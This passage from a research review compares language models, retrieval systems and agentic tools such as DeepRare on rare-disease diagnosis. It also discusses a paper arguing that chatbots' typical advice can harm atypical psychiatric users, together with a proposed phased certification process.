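| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without reasoning | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| Exomiser | 21.2% | 13.3% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B (medical) | 36.5% | 3.6% |

No language model beat the retrieval system on the rarest diseases, but the system's lead over DeepSeek is small enough to be due to chance. The lead also depends on how the researchers dealt with a serious overlap between the patient records and the disease profiles. One person's account had created 98.7% of the patient records, and the same person had contributed heavily to the profiles. Many patients' case reports had been used in writing the profile of their disease.

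For the figures above, the researchers removed a finding from the profile if the patient's own report was its only source. When they instead removed every finding that the report supported, the retrieval system fell to 5.2%, well below DeepSeek. This stricter rule probably goes too far, since it also deletes findings that other publications confirm. On 243 patients from three independent collections, the system scored 23%, with a range of 0% to 54% across collections. The researchers did not remove anything from the language models, which may have been trained on the same reports.

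The retrieval system may be most useful for identifying cases where its first suggestion is reliable. A high score for the top disease is a poor sign of reliability, because a patient with many recorded findings tends to score higher for every disease. The margin between the top two scores removes that shared advantage. The system was right about 81% of the time for the tenth of patients with the largest margins, compared with 46% for the tenth with the highest top scores. Under the stricter rule, it was right for only 12% of the patients with the largest margins.

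The margin can also fail to show that the right disease is missing from the list, because the first candidate can still be far ahead of the second. In tests on scientific articles, Jiang and colleagues found that the margin was worse than the plain score at detecting that no correct answer was available. A heart attack that closely resembles gastritis could cause a similar problem by giving gastritis a wide margin over the next candidate.

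None of the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings qualified as a confident case, compared with about a quarter of those with more than fifteen. Yet the system correctly diagnosed 19% of the first group, not far below the 24% for patients with eight to eleven findings. Having few findings is part of the medical definition of an atypical presentation, so a threshold based on margins may exclude many atypical patients whom the system could have diagnosed.

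Withholding a prediction can also do harm. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when a model withheld its prediction than when they had no model. The clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

### DeepRare

A language model can also do the retrieval itself and reason about what it finds. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, describe DeepRare, which they later published in *Nature*. A language model, DeepSeek-V3 by default, coordinates more than 40 tools in five steps:

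1. It converts the description of the patient into standard terms for medical findings.
2. It searches the web for relevant articles and a database for similar patients, and runs conventional diagnostic programs.
3. It draws up a provisional list of diseases.
4. It looks up each disease on the list and checks it against the patient. If none holds up, it goes back to collect more evidence.
5. It produces a ranked list with links to its sources.

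DeepRare addresses missing knowledge directly by adding search and checking steps to a language model. Across five public collections of patients, GPT-4o ranked the right disease first 26% of the time alone and 55% of the time as DeepRare's coordinator. DeepSeek-V3 improved from 27% to 57%. The choice of model made little difference, which suggests that most of the gain came from the search and checking steps.

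The results for unusual cases are less impressive. Zhao and colleagues looked separately at diseases with ten or fewer patients in their tests. DeepRare was more than 80% accurate on 31.8% of these diseases, compared with 23.5% for DeepSeek-V3 alone and 26.6% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. This standard is strict, since a model must diagnose every patient correctly to meet it for a disease with five or fewer patients. Diseases with few patients in the tests are not necessarily the rarest in the population.

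DeepRare's accuracy also varied with the source of the cases. It was 78% on 40 cases from research papers, which the researchers describe as often typical and well documented, and 29% on 1,875 cases from an American hospital. The published cases may have scored higher partly because they were more typical, but hospital notes also contain more irrelevant detail, and a web search may help more when the patient's case is already online.

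Genetic data helped much more consistently. A genetic test can establish a diagnosis even when the symptoms suggest a different one. Adding genetic data raised DeepRare's accuracy from 39.9% to 69.1% on the same 168 patients at a Shanghai hospital, so differences between patients cannot explain the improvement. At a second hospital, accuracy rose from 33.3% to 63.6%.

Five doctors with at least ten years of experience in rare diseases also tried to diagnose 163 of the Shanghai cases. They ranked the right disease first 54.6% of the time, compared with 64.4% for DeepRare. The doctors could use search engines, but they saw only the list of standard terms, and doctors don't usually assess patients that way.

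The remaining errors show what retrieval leaves unsolved. Three specialists reviewed 200 cases in which the right disease was missing from DeepRare's top five:

- In 41%, the system gave the wrong weight to the evidence. In one type of error, it relied on a positive antibody test that occurs in many conditions and paid too little attention to a very low enzyme level that pointed to one disease.
- In 38.5%, it chose a disease that looks almost the same as the right one.
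- In 15.5%, it chose a different but related disease.
- Only 5% involved a factual error or misuse of a source.

Most of the failures therefore occurred after the system had found reasonable information. BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), a short comment on the work, calls it a conceptual advance but says its clinical impact remains unproven.

Adding a language model to a retrieval system can also make it worse. *CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) used one to reorder a list of diseases that a conventional program had retrieved. This raised accuracy by 16 points on a collection of metabolic diseases but lowered it sharply on two collections of case reports. Over all the patients, the versions with and without the language model were each around 36% accurate. For 30% of patients, the right disease was not among the 30 retrieved, so no reordering could have put it first.

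### Matching the remedy to the cause

Retrieval depends on having the right findings to search for. *An artificial intelligence framework for end-to-end rare disease phenotyping from clinical notes* (Shyr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts findings from a patient's notes and ranks the most informative ones first. Its lists were closer to specialists' lists than an older program's were, scoring 0.70 against 0.58 for similarity. This should help when a few important findings are mixed in with a hundred irrelevant ones, as they were for the hospital patients in Eiz AlDin and colleagues' study. However, the system gives priority to uncommon, specific findings and treats fatigue as uninformative, so it suits rare diseases better than a heart attack whose only symptoms are nausea and fatigue.

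If the findings are missing altogether, the model has to ask for them. *HPOQuest* (2026) describes a system that chooses which finding to ask about next. Its benefit depended on how informative the first findings were and how much the language model already knew about the diseases, so the system may help least with the most obscure cases.

**Longer reasoning** helps more when a model overlooks evidence it has than when it lacks the knowledge. It helped with the misleading questions in mARC-QA and with recalling stored facts, while ECR-Agent's structured checks brought a small gain on altered cases. On the rarest diseases, Jiang and colleagues found that reasoning improved DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by only 1.9 points among the 849 patients that it answered both with and without reasoning. The apparent gain was almost 4 points, but the reasoning version gave no result for the other 90 patients,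 whose cases were harder than average. Extra reasoning also did little for images of unusual anatomy, probably because the models had misread them.

**Tools and feedback** help most when the medium is unfamiliar, as the strongest coding agents showed in rare programming languages. Medicine has no exact equivalent of running a program and reading the error message, but a blood test or scan can sometimes serve the same purpose.

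**Worked examples** of similar cases can help more with unusual cases than with ordinary ones. GLARE scored 7 points higher than its underlying model on all criminal charges and 12 points higher on difficult ones.

**More training** addresses low exposure, but in the study that Nguyen, Yang and colleagues reviewed, it mainly helped with the diseases in the training set. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training on worked examples improved accuracy on familiar kinds of patient but often reduced it on an unfamiliar group with rare diseases. In the same study, rewarding a model for learning how to search for similar patients worked better.

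General medical training does not reliably help either. OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model, scored 1 point lower on the rarest diseases than Llama 3.1 8B, which shares its base model. A more specialised system did better. *RareLens* (2026) compared its diagnostic model with 11 others, including GPT-5, on 8,567 cases. The model included the right disease in its top five for 79.6% of all patients at the first visit. The hardest cases remained difficult even for this model, which ranked the right disease first in 15.3% of the cases that at least ten of the others got wrong.

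Generated cases can supplement scarce real ones. Shyr and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write artificial notes based on the recorded findings of 2,671 real patients, and used them to train some of the models that extract findings in their system. Because the findings came from real people, the notes could include combinations that no textbook lists. Notes generated from a textbook's list of symptoms would be more likely to add canonical cases. The system worked on real notes from a hospital that had contributed no training data, though the generated notes may explain only part of that result.

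### When the user is atypical

All these remedies aim to make answers more accurate. *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (Garcia, Chua and Brah, 2025) argues that an answer can suit most people and still harm an unusual user. Its example is a person with undertreated paranoid schizophrenia who tells a chatbot that a drug cartel is after them and asks what to do. Advice to call the police or hide would be sensible for most people who might write this, but it could reinforce this person's delusion.

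The argument is that language models produce responses that are typical given their training data, and that these responses are appropriate for people who interpret language in the usual way. Psychiatric patients are more likely than others to interpret it differently, so a typical response is more likely to be wrong for them.

Garcia and colleagues argue that making the model more truthful would not solve this. A chatbot usually cannot check whether a cartel is really pursuing someone. Even if it could confirm that the belief was false, it would have to choose between acknowledging the person's distress, gently challenging the belief and changing the subject. Psychiatrists use all three, depending on the patient's condition and how much trust they have built.

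More training data would help with well-studied groups of patients, whom the researchers call "typically atypical", but some people's circumstances fit no group. The researchers imagine an anxious patient who is running out of medication during a snowstorm while their partner is stranded at work. "Call your partner" is normally good advice for this patient, but here it could increase the panic. The chatbot could ask questions first, but a person in crisis may be unable to answer them, and the chatbot can't see facial expressions or body language through text.

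As a safeguard, they propose introducing chatbots in four phases, a process they call Dynamic Contextual Certification:

1. Clinicians closely supervise the chatbot with low-risk patients, such as people with mild depression.
2. They extend it to related groups, testing each one separately.
3. Wider use begins, but only for the groups and settings in which the earlier phases found it safe.
4. Monitoring continues, and regulators or providers can withdraw approval after new evidence or a major update to the model.

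The first step of the argument is weaker than it looks, because a language model's response depends on the whole conversation. The typical response to someone who has shown signs of paranoia can differ from the typical response to a stranger, and post-training can also teach a model to respond cautiously to such messages. The paper doesn't measure how often chatbots give harmful advice in these cases, so it shows that the risk is plausible but not how large it is. Researchers could test for this risk by giving chatbots pairs of conversations that end in the same message about a cartel, with earlier signs of delusion in only one, and having psychiatrists judge the replies.

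Garcia and colleagues also consider the objection that a slow introduction would do more harm than it prevents, because few users are affected and the delay would keep people from getting help. They respond that about 23% of Americans have some form of mental illness, though not all of them interpret language atypically, and that rare but severe harms justify strong precautions. They accept that the patient in the snowstorm could not have seen a therapist either, and that a chatbot with a limited role might still help. Whether the delay is worthwhile therefore depends partly on what help patients would have without the chatbot. The first phase could measure this by including a comparison group.
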